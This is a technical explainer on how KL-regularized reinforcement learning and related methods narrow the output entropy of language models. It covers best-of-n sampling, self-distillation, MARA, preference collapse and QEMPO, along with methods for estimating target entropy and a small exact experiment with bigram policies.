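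Best-of-n sampling improves outputs without any training, and it does have a definite distribution. If no two rewards tie, an output that beats a fraction F of reference outputs has its probability multiplied by n·F^(n−1). Averaging the log of this factor gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of

log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that, with ties, best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This limit is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Unlike the target's divergence, it does not depend on the scale of the reward. For a Gaussian reward with σ/β = 10, the target's divergence is 50 nats, and best-of-n would need about e⁵¹ samples to reach that.

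For a pass-or-fail reward with ties broken at random, best-of-n has a pass rate of 1 − (1 − p)^n and leaves the relative probabilities of accepted outputs unchanged, so its distribution is identical to the ordinary target at some β. In the five-output example, the best of three samples passes 87.5% of the time, which corresponds to β = 0.514.

For most graded rewards, the best-of-n distribution differs from the target. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from a given target. When the two have equal mean rewards, the Pythagorean identity implies that this divergence is also how much further best-of-n is from the reference policy than the target is. With a Gaussian reward, the best of 16 samples scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean and diverges from the reference by 1.84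 nats, while the target with the same mean reward diverges by 1.56 nats. The small difference suggests that moderate improvements in reward need not reduce entropy much, whichever method a developer uses.

### Self-distillation favors the familiar solution

In on-policy self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a correct solution in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the best policy when the teacher is the fixed reference policy and the objective includes a KL penalty of weight β:

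π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(i(y)/(1 + β))

Here i(y) is the average of log[π_ref(y | demonstration)/π_ref(y)] over the demonstrations. It is positive if seeing a correct solution makes y more likely.

The formula contains no reward, and two correct outputs can have different values of i. Suppose one correct solution is twice as likely as another, and the demonstrations multiply that ratio by 4. At β = 1, the ratio under the target is 2 × √4 = 4. With a pass-or-fail reward, it would have stayed at 2. Demonstrations often come from the model's own correct outputs, so they tend to resemble the solutions it already prefers. A loss of entropy among accepted outputs would show that ordinary pass-or-fail training had missed its target, but it does not show this for self-distillation, because this narrowing is part of the target.

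In a simulation with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation collapsed at every β onto the region the starting policy slightly favored. GRPO kept both regions at every β above zero. The formula alone does not imply a collapse this complete, because the exponent 1/(1 + β) is at most 1. But the simulation built the teacher from the current student, so any preference the student picked up in one round also shaped the next.

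### Are the usual targets collapsed?

GX-Chen and colleagues write that "collapse is the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution." They say this happens in two common settings, one where the KL penalty is weak and rewards vary, and one where correct answers earn equal rewards but have very different reference probabilities.

The target necessarily narrows among good outputs only when the penalty is weak and rewards vary. When rewards are equal, the target just keeps the reference policy's existing imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they want *all* high-reward outputs to have high probability, which was not true of the reference policy either. By that standard, a target can be collapsed even if it has more entropy than the reference policy.

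Their remedy is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the rewards of good but unlikely outputs. For each batch of sampled outputs, it works as follows:

1. Set a threshold τ, and treat outputs with a reward of at least τ as good.
2. Among the good outputs, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good output y with r(z) + β·log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.
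4. Update the policy with the new rewards.

When these rewards go into the formula for the target, π_ref(y) cancels, so every good output gets the same weight, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β). In the five-output example at β = 0.5, the anchor is B, and the rewards of A and C rise to 1.39 and 1.10. The new target gives A, B and C a probability of 0.302 each. Its outputs pass 90.7% of the time, and its entropy is 1.370 nats, compared with 1.327 for the ordinary target at the same pass rate.

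The method works well if the threshold reliably identifies good outputs. It could work poorly for long texts, because a verifier that checks only the final answer would also accept a vast number of rambling solutions. A target that gives every accepted solution equal probability would put most of its probability on text that is very unlikely under the reference policy. In practice, training uses only outputs sampled from the current policy and stops long before it reaches this target.

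GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA in their creative-question experiment, where they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts for three epochs with no entropy bonus. They then sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to each question in a separate test set and scored them with a reward model not used in training. The two MARA rows are for the two directions of the KL penalty.

| Model | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
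|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, KL(π‖π_ref) | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, KL(π_ref‖π) | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

N-gram diversity measures variety in word sequences, and semantic diversity is the average distance between embeddings of the answers. The last column is an estimate of how many of the ten answers are meaningfully different. MARA did better than GRPO and RLOO on test reward, n-gram diversity and distinct answers. Its clearest gain in distinct answers was with the reversed penalty, where it scored 4.62 and RLOO scored 3.88. Each score has a standard error of about 0.25, so the difference is roughly twice its own standard error if the errors are independent. With the usual penalty, the gain over RLOO is only 0.26.

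The experiment is weaker evidence that ordinary training had collapsed. GRPO and RLOO lowered semantic diversity, but they raised n-gram diversity and left the number of distinct answers almost unchanged. None of these measures is entropy, and the experiment did not measure how close any model came to its target.

### Preferences pushed to extremes

Another criticism starts from what the reward represents. RLHF reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two outputs equals the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. Putting this into the ratio formula gives

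odds under π* = (odds under π_ref) × (odds of people's preference)^(1/β)

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this distorts preferences even if the reward model is perfect. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference policy gives both equal probability, the target gives the majority's answer a probability of 69% at β = 0.05 and 98% at β = 0.01. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's answer has almost no probability, *preference collapse*. They also note that stopping training early cannot remove the bias entirely, because the target itself is biased.

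Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give an example in which an 80/20 preference becomes 99.99991% to 0.00009%. The formula gives about the same split at β = 0.1, since 4¹⁰ is roughly a million.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but in both examples the extreme odds come from the exponent 1/β, so a stronger penalty would make them less extreme. At β = 1 with a neutral reference policy, the target would match people's preferences exactly, but the reference policy is rarely neutral. If it gives only 10% probability to the answer that 80% of people prefer, the target at β = 1 gives that answer 31%. So β controls both how much the target exaggerates preferences and how closely it follows the reference policy.

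Slocum and colleagues separate these two roles. Since the KL divergence is average surprisal minus entropy, they give the entropy a weight α and the average surprisal (the cross-entropy) a weight β. The target becomes

π_ref^(β/α)·exp(r/α)

If α = β, this is the ordinary objective. A larger α is the same as adding an entropy bonus of weight α − β, which raises the temperature of the ordinary target over whole outputs. Raising the temperature separately at each token can have a different effect. In one of the paper's examples, a conventionally trained model sampled at a token temperature of 1.4 produced a story that broke down into fragments partway through, while a model trained with α/β = 2 wrote a coherent one.

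Xiao and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with an entropy term of weight 1. The target is then proportional to exp(r), and its odds of producing one answer rather than another equal the odds that people prefer that answer. Because this objective has no reference policy to favor fluent text, they need a variant for language that restricts it to responses resembling natural language. The divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so most of the mismatch remained.

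### More entropy at the same quality?

*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes QEMPO, a method that looks for the policy with the most entropy among those whose mean reward is at least that of the ordinary RLHF target. The solution is the maximum-entropy policy described earlier, proportional to exp(λr). Its entropy is at least that of the RLHF target, because the RLHF target also satisfies the constraint.

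A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the divergence from π_ref to that of the RLHF target. Writing λ₁ and λ₂ for the multipliers on the reward and divergence constraints, the solution is proportional to

π_ref^(λ₂/(1+λ₂))·exp(λ₁r/(1+λ₂))

Pan and colleagues prove that this policy has at least as much entropy as the RLHF target if λ₁/λ₂ = 1/β. Under that condition, the policy is the RLHF target raised to the power λ₂/(1 + λ₂), which cannot lower entropy. But among policies with at least the RLHF target's mean reward, the target is the unique closest to π_ref, so it is the only policy that satisfies both constraints. Any policy with more entropy must therefore have a lower mean reward or a larger divergence from π_ref.

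They also claim that QEMPO has more entropy than QEMPO-KL, provided that λ ≤ λ₁/(1 + λ₂) and that λλ₂/λ₁ is sufficiently small. Their experiments on a fixed preference dataset don't meet these conditions, because the coefficients they report give λ = 250, well above the limit of 71, and λλ₂/λ₁ = 2.5. The same coefficients satisfy λ₁/λ₂ = 1/β, so the QEMPO-KL target in these experiments is the RLHF target with an entropy bonus of 0.004 added to a KL penalty of 0.01.

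They trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and sampled answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Both versions produced more diverse answers than RLHF on all four models, and GPT-4o rated their quality as comparable or better. These results support the methods in practice, but the theorems don't guarantee extra entropy without lower reward or higher divergence.

### When is a narrow policy the right one?

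A loss of entropy that the objective implies is not necessarily a fault. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, the opposing view was that a policy with no entropy may be right if one output is best. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water gains nothing from varied answers. On this view, a collapsed target is a problem only if the reward misrepresents what people want, and the remedy is a better reward.

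Matching people's preferences is also not always desirable. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the share of customers who prefer each dish matters. But they also cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% in comparisons involving trained labelers. On a factual question, some of that disagreement is error, and a policy that matched it would give wrong answers by design.

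The case for variety is strongest when people use several outputs together. The average reward scores each output separately, so ten different good story ideas score no higher than ten copies of an equally good one. A more accurate reward model would not change this, because the value of the set is not a property of any single output. A reward can include that value if each output's score depends on the other samples. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* tests such a reward in a version of GRPO, on a task of finding paths through a graph where each route passes through a different category of objects, such as birds or fruits. Each output gets a bonus equal to the fraction of other outputs in its group that share no categories with it. The model trained this way explored significantly more categories than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

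## How can the expected narrowing be computed for a real model and compared with measurements?

Samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate the target's entropy if the reward is pass or fail. With graded rewards, the estimate can require more samples than anyone could draw. In that case, one can still check whether the policy matches any target by using the mean reward and KL divergence that training runs usually log.

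### Pass-or-fail rewards

The calculation for one prompt has four steps:

1. Draw outputs from π_ref and record whether each one passes. Also record its surprisal, counting the token that ends the text.
2. Estimate p as the fraction of outputs that pass.
3. Estimate H₁ as the mean surprisal of the accepted outputs plus log p, and H₀ as the mean surprisal of the rejected outputs plus log(1 − p).
4. Add 1/β to the log-odds of p to get the target's pass rate μ, and calculate H(π*) = h(μ) + μ·H₁ + (1 − μ)·H₀.

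Suppose that 300 of 1,000 samples from the reference model pass, with a mean surprisal of 180 nats, and that the other 700 have a mean of 230 nats. The reference entropy is then 215 nats, and the entropy is 178.8 nats among passing samples (H₁) and 229.6 nats among failing ones (H₀). At β = 0.33, 90% of samples from the target distribution pass and its entropy is 184.2 nats, so the implied narrowing is 30.8 nats. The KL divergence accounts for 0.8 nats of this, and the fall in mean surprisal accounts for the other 30.

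The result is only as precise as the two mean surprisals. If surprisal has a standard deviation of 40 nats within each group, the standard error of the implied narrowing is about 1.7 nats. That is small compared with 30.8 nats, but more than twice 0.69 nats, the most entropy a target can lose when right and wrong outputs are equally varied. Averaging over 500 such prompts would reduce the error to less than 0.1 nats. Hard prompts need the most samples, because at a pass rate of 1%, only about ten of 1,000 outputs are accepted.

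The trained policy's entropy can be estimated from its own samples alone. Its overall entropy is the mean of −log π over all its outputs. Its entropy among accepted outputs is the mean of −log π over those outputs, plus the log of the fraction accepted. For the target policy, the entropy among accepted outputs is H₁ at every β.

### Graded rewards

With a graded reward, the reference samples need weights. Give each output the weight w = exp(r/β). The average weight estimates Z, and weighted averages of reward and surprisal estimate the target's averages. Since the target's KL divergence from π_ref is its mean reward divided by β, minus log Z,

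H(π*) = (weighted mean surprisal) − (weighted mean reward)/β + log Z

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that it typically requires about exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)) samples and that far fewer are not enough. The average of log(π*/π_ref) over the target's outputs is KL(π*‖π_ref). If the log ratio stays close to that average, a typical output of the target is exp(KL) times as likely under the target as under the reference policy, so the reference policy produces such outputs only about once in exp(KL) draws.

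For a pass-or-fail reward, the divergence never exceeds −log p, so at most about 1/p samples are needed. For a Gaussian reward with a standard deviation of 1, the number needed is about 7 at β = 0.5, 270,000 at β = 0.2 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.1. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the log of π*/π_ref has a standard deviation of 1/β under the target. At β = 0.2, a safe number of samples could be e⁵, or about 150, times higher.

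A sample that is too small can give a plausible but wrong answer. The estimated divergence equals log n minus the entropy of the normalized weights, so it cannot exceed log n, where n is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples the limit is 6.9 nats, even if the true divergence is 50. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses the same quantity to define an effective sample size, n divided by the exponential of the estimated divergence. When the effective sample size is close to 1, a single output has nearly all the weight.

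The usual safeguard, checking that the estimated variance is small, is unreliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this variance will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however different the two distributions are. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and accepting the estimate if that average is below a threshold such as 0.01.

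Even that test can fail, as they show with an example. Suppose the reference policy gives a million outputs equal probability, and one of them has half of the target's probability. A thousand reference samples will almost certainly miss that output, so all their weights will be equal. A reliable estimate needs well over a million samples, although exp(KL) is only about 500. The log of π*/π_ref is about 13 for that output and −0.7 for the rest, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) explains that the sample size must exceed exp(KL) by enough to cover such fluctuations. A rare output that exploits a flaw in a reward model could cause the same problem.

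Sampling from a policy closer to the target would reduce the number of samples needed. The trained policy is an obvious candidate. Its samples have weights π_ref·exp(r/β)/π, which are all equal if training has reached the target. But the weights may also look equal if the policy has collapsed, because the sample won't include outputs the policy no longer produces. A low-variance result from the trained policy's samples is therefore weak evidence against excess narrowing.

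### A check from logged reward and KL

By the Pythagorean identity, a policy's extra divergence, compared with the target that has the same mean reward, is its distance from that target:

KL(trained‖π_ref) − (minimum KL for that mean reward) = KL(trained‖matching target)

For a pass-or-fail reward, the minimum comes from the earlier formula for the target's divergence, with the trained policy's pass rate as μ. If p = 0.3 and μ = 0.9, it is

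0.9 × log 3 + 0.1 × log(1/7) = 0.989 − 0.195 = 0.79 nats

If the logged divergence on this prompt is 5 nats, the policy is 4.2 nats from the target with the same pass rate. The calculation doesn't use the run's β, because the pass rate determines which target to compare with. That target's β is 1 divided by the rise in log-odds, or 0.33. If the run's β was 0.05, the policy has gained less reward than the target for that β would, but has moved several times further from the reference than its reward gain required.

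*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives a chain rule for outputs sorted into classes, in which the KL divergence between two policies is the divergence between their class probabilities plus the average divergence within classes. With two classes, accepted and rejected, the first term is the 0.79 nats. The second term, the extra 4.2 nats, measures how far training has changed the relative probabilities within each class, which the target leaves unchanged.

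For a graded reward, take the trained policy's mean reward m on the prompt. Its divergence from the target with strength λ is KL(trained‖π_ref) − λm + log Z(λ), which cannot be negative. So for every λ,

KL(trained‖π_ref) ≥ λm − log Z(λ)

and the largest value of the right-hand side is the minimum KL, as Dymetman shows for any bounded reward. Estimating it takes only a sample of reference rewards, without surprisals. If the sample misses the highest-scoring outputs, it tends to make Z too small and the minimum too large, which hides excess divergence. If m is above every sampled reward, the estimated minimum grows without limit as λ increases, and the check is useless.

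A policy can be far from its target without being less varied, for example if it has changed its style. Expressing both divergences as mean surprisal minus entropy gives

excess narrowing = KL(trained‖matching target) − (trained policy's mean surprisal − matching target's)

with surprisal measured under π_ref throughout. For the collapsed policy in the five-output example, the distance is 0.628 nats and the difference in surprisal is only −0.009, which gives the same 0.638 nats of excess as before. In a large model, the difference in surprisal could be many nats in either direction.

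The logged divergence must cover whole outputs and be averaged over samples from the trained policy. The simplest estimate averages log(π/π_ref) over those samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is noisy and can be negative. They instead replace the log-ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position, which are already available. They prove that this leaves the expected value unchanged and never increases the variance. Their estimator was the most stable in tests on GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews. The estimator common in GRPO code is never negative, but its variance can be unbounded.

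### One prompt at a time

Putting average pass rates over a whole dataset into the formula makes the minimum too low. Suppose that π_ref passes one prompt 2% of the time and another 58%, and that training reaches the exact target for β = 0.19 on both. The pass rates rise to 80% and 99.6%, and the divergences are 2.65 and 0.52 nats, an average of 1.59. The average pass rate rises from 30% to 90%, for which the formula gives only 0.79 nats, so averaging first would make the policy appear to have 0.8 nats of excess divergence when it has none.

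The error is always in this direction because KL divergence is jointly convex in the two distributions. The error arises because each prompt has its own normalizer Z. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about training, where an average reward across prompts cannot replace each prompt's normalizer.

Small samples cause the opposite error. Because of the same convexity, noisy estimates of p and μ make the estimated minimum too high on average, which hides excess. If π_ref passes a prompt 2% of the time, 16 samples will contain no passes 72% of the time, and the estimated minimum is then infinite for any policy that ever passes. These prompts need more samples, because dropping them would bias the results towards easy prompts.

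Treating each prompt separately provides a second test. Under the ordinary objective, the log-odds of passing should rise by the same 1/β on every prompt. If they rise by 5 on some prompts and 1 on others, and sampling error can't explain the difference, no single β describes the policy, even if the policy matches the target for some β on each prompt.

### From whole outputs to tokens

Language models generate one token at a time, and their entropy adds up in the same way. An output's surprisal under its own policy is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Averaging each term over the possible next tokens gives

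H(π) = expected sum of next-token entropies along π's outputs

This is also a better way to estimate entropy, for the reason Amini and colleagues give for KL divergence, but it works only if the preceding text is sampled from π. Next-token entropies measured on a fixed set of texts do not add up to the entropy of a policy's outputs.

The target has a token-level form too. Let s be the text so far and a the next token. Zhang shows that

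π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × E[exp(r/β) | s, a] / E[exp(r/β) | s]

where both averages are over the ways π_ref might complete the text. For a pass-or-fail reward, E[exp(r/β) | s] is 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × (chance that π_ref passes from s). As β goes to 0, the exponential dominates, and the target multiplies each token's probability by

(chance of success after the token) / (chance of success before it)

Suppose two tokens are equally likely and lead to success 60% and 20% of the time, so the chance of success before the choice is 40%. The target multiplies their probabilities by 1.5 and 0.5, giving 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.562 nats. A token that leaves the chance of success unchanged keeps its probability. Along any accepted output, the chance of success goes from p at the start to 1 at the end, so the factors multiply to 1/p. For p = 0.3, their logs add up to 1.2 nats,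 however long the output is.

A loss of 0.69 nats over 2,000 tokens averages 0.00035 nats per token. If a training plot shows the average entropy per token falling from 0.3 to 0.2 nats over outputs of that length, the total loss is 200 nats. The target could account for that only if rejected outputs were far more varied than accepted ones.

Some algorithms use a different target at each token, reweighting the token by the exponential of its *advantage* divided by β. The advantage is the change in expected reward from choosing that token if the reference policy writes the rest. Zhang shows that these token-level targets generally don't combine into π*. In the example above, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. At β = 0.05, the advantage rule makes the better token about 3,000 times as likely as the other, whereas π* makes it 3 times as likely. The ratio is smaller under π* because later tokens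 chosen by π* can still make up for a worse start, while the advantage is calculated with π_ref writing the rest of the text.

The calculation needs another correction when a model uses tools that respond at random. Reweighting whole transcripts by exp(r/β) would change the probabilities of the tool's responses as well as the model's choices, but a policy controls only the model's choices. If a coin flip inside the tool decides whether an output passes, the best policy is π_ref, even though the filtered transcripts contain only winning flips. Zhang computes the target by working backwards through the model's choices while holding the tool's probabilities fixed.

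### Length and per-token averages

When output length changes, the average entropy per token and the total entropy can move in opposite directions. Suppose outputs have 1,000 tokens and 300 nats of entropy before training, and 2,000 tokens and 400 nats after it. Entropy per token has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2 nats, but total entropy has risen by 100 nats.

Entropy per token can also be averaged in two ways. If half of a model's answers have 100 tokens at 0.5 nats each and half have 900 tokens at 0.1 nats each, pooling all the tokens gives an average of 0.14 nats, while averaging within each answer first gives 0.3. Only the pooled average can be multiplied by the mean length of 500 tokens to get the correct total entropy, 70 nats per answer. The average taken within answers first can change just because the mix of lengths changes. If long answers became nine times as common as short ones, it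 would fall from 0.3 to 0.14 without any token becoming more predictable.

A training plot can therefore be compared with the target only if its average is pooled and the mean length is known at both points.

### Other measures of variety

Researchers often measure diversity by the number of different answers or the similarity of texts. For a pass-or-fail reward, one can estimate any such measure under the target by building a sample from reference outputs, because the target keeps the relative probabilities among accepted outputs and among rejected ones. With 300 accepted and 700 rejected outputs and a target pass rate of 90%, the sample consists of all the accepted outputs and 33 rejected ones chosen at random. Applying the measure to equal-sized sets from this sample and from the trained policy gives a fair comparison.

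The *collision probability*, the chance that two samples are identical, is the sum of the squared probabilities. Its negative log is the Rényi entropy of order 2. For any order α other than 1, the Rényi entropy is log(Σ π(y)^α)/(1 − α), and it approaches the ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. If C₁ and C₀ are the collision probabilities among accepted and rejected outputs, the target's is

μ²·C₁ + (1 − μ)²·C₀

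In the five-output example, this rises from 0.216 under the reference policy to 0.289 at β = 0.5, and to 0.363 as β goes to 0. For a Gaussian reward and a uniform reference policy, the Rényi entropy of order 2 falls by σ²/β², twice as much as ordinary entropy. This holds until a few outputs dominate. A measured loss of Rényi entropy therefore cannot be compared with a target computed for ordinary entropy, or vice versa.

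Collision probability is more useful for final answers than for long texts, because two long texts are almost never identical. The fraction of matching pairs in a sample estimates this probability correctly on average, even when the sample is small. Shannon entropy computed from answer counts is too low on average, and with 16 samples it cannot exceed log 16, or 2.77 nats.

Outputs can be grouped into classes of equivalents, for example by final answer. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* shows that if all outputs in a class have the same reward, the target keeps their relative probabilities from the reference, and the problem reduces to choosing among classes. Suppose π_ref gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Its entropy over answers is 1.97 nats. With a pass/fail reward, a target that passes 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.52 nats.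 If a reward model scores paraphrases differently, the target multiplies each class's probability by the average of exp(r/β) within it, and the wording within the class narrows too.

Diversity across prompts can fall more than diversity within them. Suppose a model always names the hero of a story Elena or Marcus, and chooses Elena 90% of the time on one prompt and 10% on another. If the reward favors Elena by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the target chooses Elena 99.9% of the time on the first prompt and 94% on the second. The average entropy within prompts falls by 0.21 nats, from 0.33 to 0.11. For a pool of stories from both prompts, it falls by 0.56 nats, from 0.69 to 0.13. Someone who reads one answer to each of many prompts sees the pooled loss, and comparing it with the target requires pooling the target's outputs in the same way.

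### Sampling temperature

All these formulas apply to the distributions that training used, usually at temperature 1. Sampling at a lower temperature makes each token more predictable, so measuring the trained policy at 0.7 and the reference at 1 would show narrowing that training did not cause.

Using the same lower temperature for both doesn't fully solve the problem, because the formulas for π* no longer apply. Sampling tokens at a temperature of 0.5 squares each next-token probability and renormalizes, which differs from squaring the probabilities of whole outputs. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* derives the difference from the Rényi entropy of what follows each token. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, but the continuations of the first have 2 nats more Rényi entropy of order 2. Lowering the token-level temperature leaves the two equally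 likely, while squaring whole-output probabilities makes the second e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the first. It is simpler to measure everything at the training temperature, without cutting off unlikely tokens.

### Mistakes that look like excess narrowing

Several mistakes make the target seem more varied than it is, so a policy that matches the real target appears to have lost too much entropy.

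- The reward's scale is wrong. In the example with 300 accepted samples, rewards of 1 and 0 at β = 0.5 imply a narrowing of 23.5 nats. If the verifier actually returned +1 and −1, the figure is 34.0, and the difference of 10.5 nats would look like excess.
- The reference policy moved during training. If training reaches its target and then continues with that target as the new reference, the rewards accumulate, and k rounds give π_ref·exp(kr/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.1. Zhang's method measures the penalty from the policy that generated the data, so in its whole-output version the implied narrowing grows as training continues.
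- There are too few samples for a graded reward. Since the estimated divergence cannot exceed log n, the estimated narrowing will usually be too small.

The first two errors change only the strength λ. The policy is still the target for some β, so the minimum-KL check correctly shows no excess. The check is therefore a useful second step whenever the entropy calculation suggests a large excess.

If a developer fine-tuned the model on example answers before reinforcement learning, π_ref is usually the fine-tuned model, and measuring from the original base model would count the effects of fine-tuning as effects of reinforcement learning. Zhang notes that the software that generates text may also assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with identical weights. These differences can add up over thousands of tokens, so the same software should compute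 all the log-probabilities.

The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that per-token penalties add up to the KL divergence over whole sequences when later tokens are not discounted. GRPO's estimator has the right average, but subtracting it from the reward gives the wrong gradient, and Shah and colleagues saw training collapse when they did this. Comparing such a policy with π* would still measure its distance from π* correctly, but the missing entropy could not be attributed to imperfect optimization of the intended objective, because the penalty itself was faulty.

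## Where the target is known exactly, do trained policies keep its entropy?

For a large language model, the target's entropy is an estimate, and an error in that estimate can look like excess narrowing. In a small enough problem, one can list every output and compute the target exactly. In some larger problems, the rewards alone determine the proportions that the target must keep. In experiments of both kinds, some policies ended up with less entropy than their targets, even though training used the standard KL penalty.

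### Twenty-seven sequences

Dymetman trained a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible outputs. The verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference policy chooses each token from a slightly uneven distribution that depends on all the earlier tokens. About 35% of its samples pass, and its entropy is about 3.1 nats. The filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0 nats.

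The trained policy is a *bigram* model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It therefore can't represent the filtered distribution, in which the third token always matches the first, whatever the second is.

Dymetman computed the objective and its gradient exactly by summing over all 27 sequences, so there was no sampling noise. He ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent for each value of β. The table compares his results with the target's entropy, which comes from the pass-or-fail formula with p = 0.35, H₁ = 2.0 and H₀ = 2.7 (the value that gives the reference policy an entropy of 3.1 nats).

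| λ | β | Target's entropy | Trained policy's entropy | Implied narrowing | Excess narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.52 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

At β = 0.5, the trained policy's entropy is close to its target's. As β shrinks, the target's entropy loss relative to the reference policy levels off at about 1.1 nats, but the trained policy keeps losing entropy. At β = 0.01, the target accounts for only about a third of the trained policy's entropy loss. The effective number of outputs is then about 22 for the reference policy, 7.4 for the target and 1.04 for the trained policy.

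The collapse happened in two stages. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three "diagonal" sequences, (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2). By β = 0.1, it put 97% on (0,0,0) alone, rising to 99.6% at β = 0.01. Dymetman also found the collapse with eight random reference policies. At β = 0.02, the policies trained from them passed 99.6% of the time on average, with a mean entropy of 0.23 nats.

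### The policy class and the optimizer

Dymetman attributes the collapse to the limits of the policy class. A language model can easily memorize one accepted output, because it only has to make each token of that output likely. Matching the filtered distribution is harder, because the choices at every branching point have to fit together. When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs a much larger divergence from the reference, so training moves toward policies that pass reliably, which tend to be concentrated. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

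The argument explains the first stage of the collapse well. A bigram policy chooses the last token from the middle one alone, so if it sometimes puts the same middle token after two different first tokens, the last token will sometimes fail to match the first. A bigram policy that always passes must therefore pair each middle token with a single first token, which leaves at most three possible sequences. Its entropy is at most log 3, or 1.10 nats, compared with 2.0 for the target. At small β, the policy class accounts for at least 0.9 nats of the excess entropy loss.

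However, restricting the policy to bigrams does not force it to go from three sequences to one. A bigram policy can give the diagonal sequences any probabilities by choosing the first token freely and then copying it twice. One such policy is the reference policy conditioned on the diagonal, which training can approach as closely as we like but not reach, since a softmax never gives exact zeros. Its divergence from the reference is minus the log of the probability that the reference gives to the diagonal.

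Dymetman's figures are enough to compare the two. The diagonal sequences have about 51% of the filtered distribution's probability. The collapsed policy has a total variation distance of about 0.67 from the filtered distribution. For a policy that gives only one accepted output, this distance is 1 minus the filtered probability of that output, so (0,0,0) has about 33%. Multiplying by the reference pass rate of 0.35 gives the two divergences:

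- all three diagonal sequences: −log(0.35 × 0.51) = 1.72 nats
- (0,0,0) alone: −log(0.35 × 0.33) = 2.16 nats

Both policies always pass, so the one with three sequences scores higher at every β. Some other set of three sequences might do better, but a single sequence is never the best choice. If the diagonal sequences keep roughly the proportions they had at β = 0.2, the better policy has an entropy of about 0.9 nats. So of the 2.0 nats of excess at β = 0.01, roughly 1.1 come from the limited class and the other 0.9 from gradient ascent failing to find the best policy within it. There was little to gain from finding it, since the two scores differ by only 0.44β, or 0.0044.

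Another test by Dymetman supports this split. He gave the policy access to both earlier tokens, so it could represent the target exactly. With small β, the policy still collapsed under exact gradient ascent from the reference policy, but starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. He gives no figures for these runs, but the different results from the two starting points show that the path of training matters as well as the objective.

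In this larger class, the objective equals a constant minus β·KL(π‖π*), so it is concave in the output probabilities. The policy can change those probabilities in any direction, so the gradient is zero only at the target. The collapsed policy seems to have settled on one sequence, but it is still moving toward the target, so slowly that thousands of steps make little difference.

For comparison, Dymetman looked for bigram policies close to the filtered distribution. He cites the one that minimizes KL(filtered‖π) as evidence that bigram policies can do much better. It keeps far more variety, but its outputs pass only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference policy's 35%. A developer who wanted correct outputs would not choose it, so it is a poor guide to how much entropy a successful bigram policy could keep.

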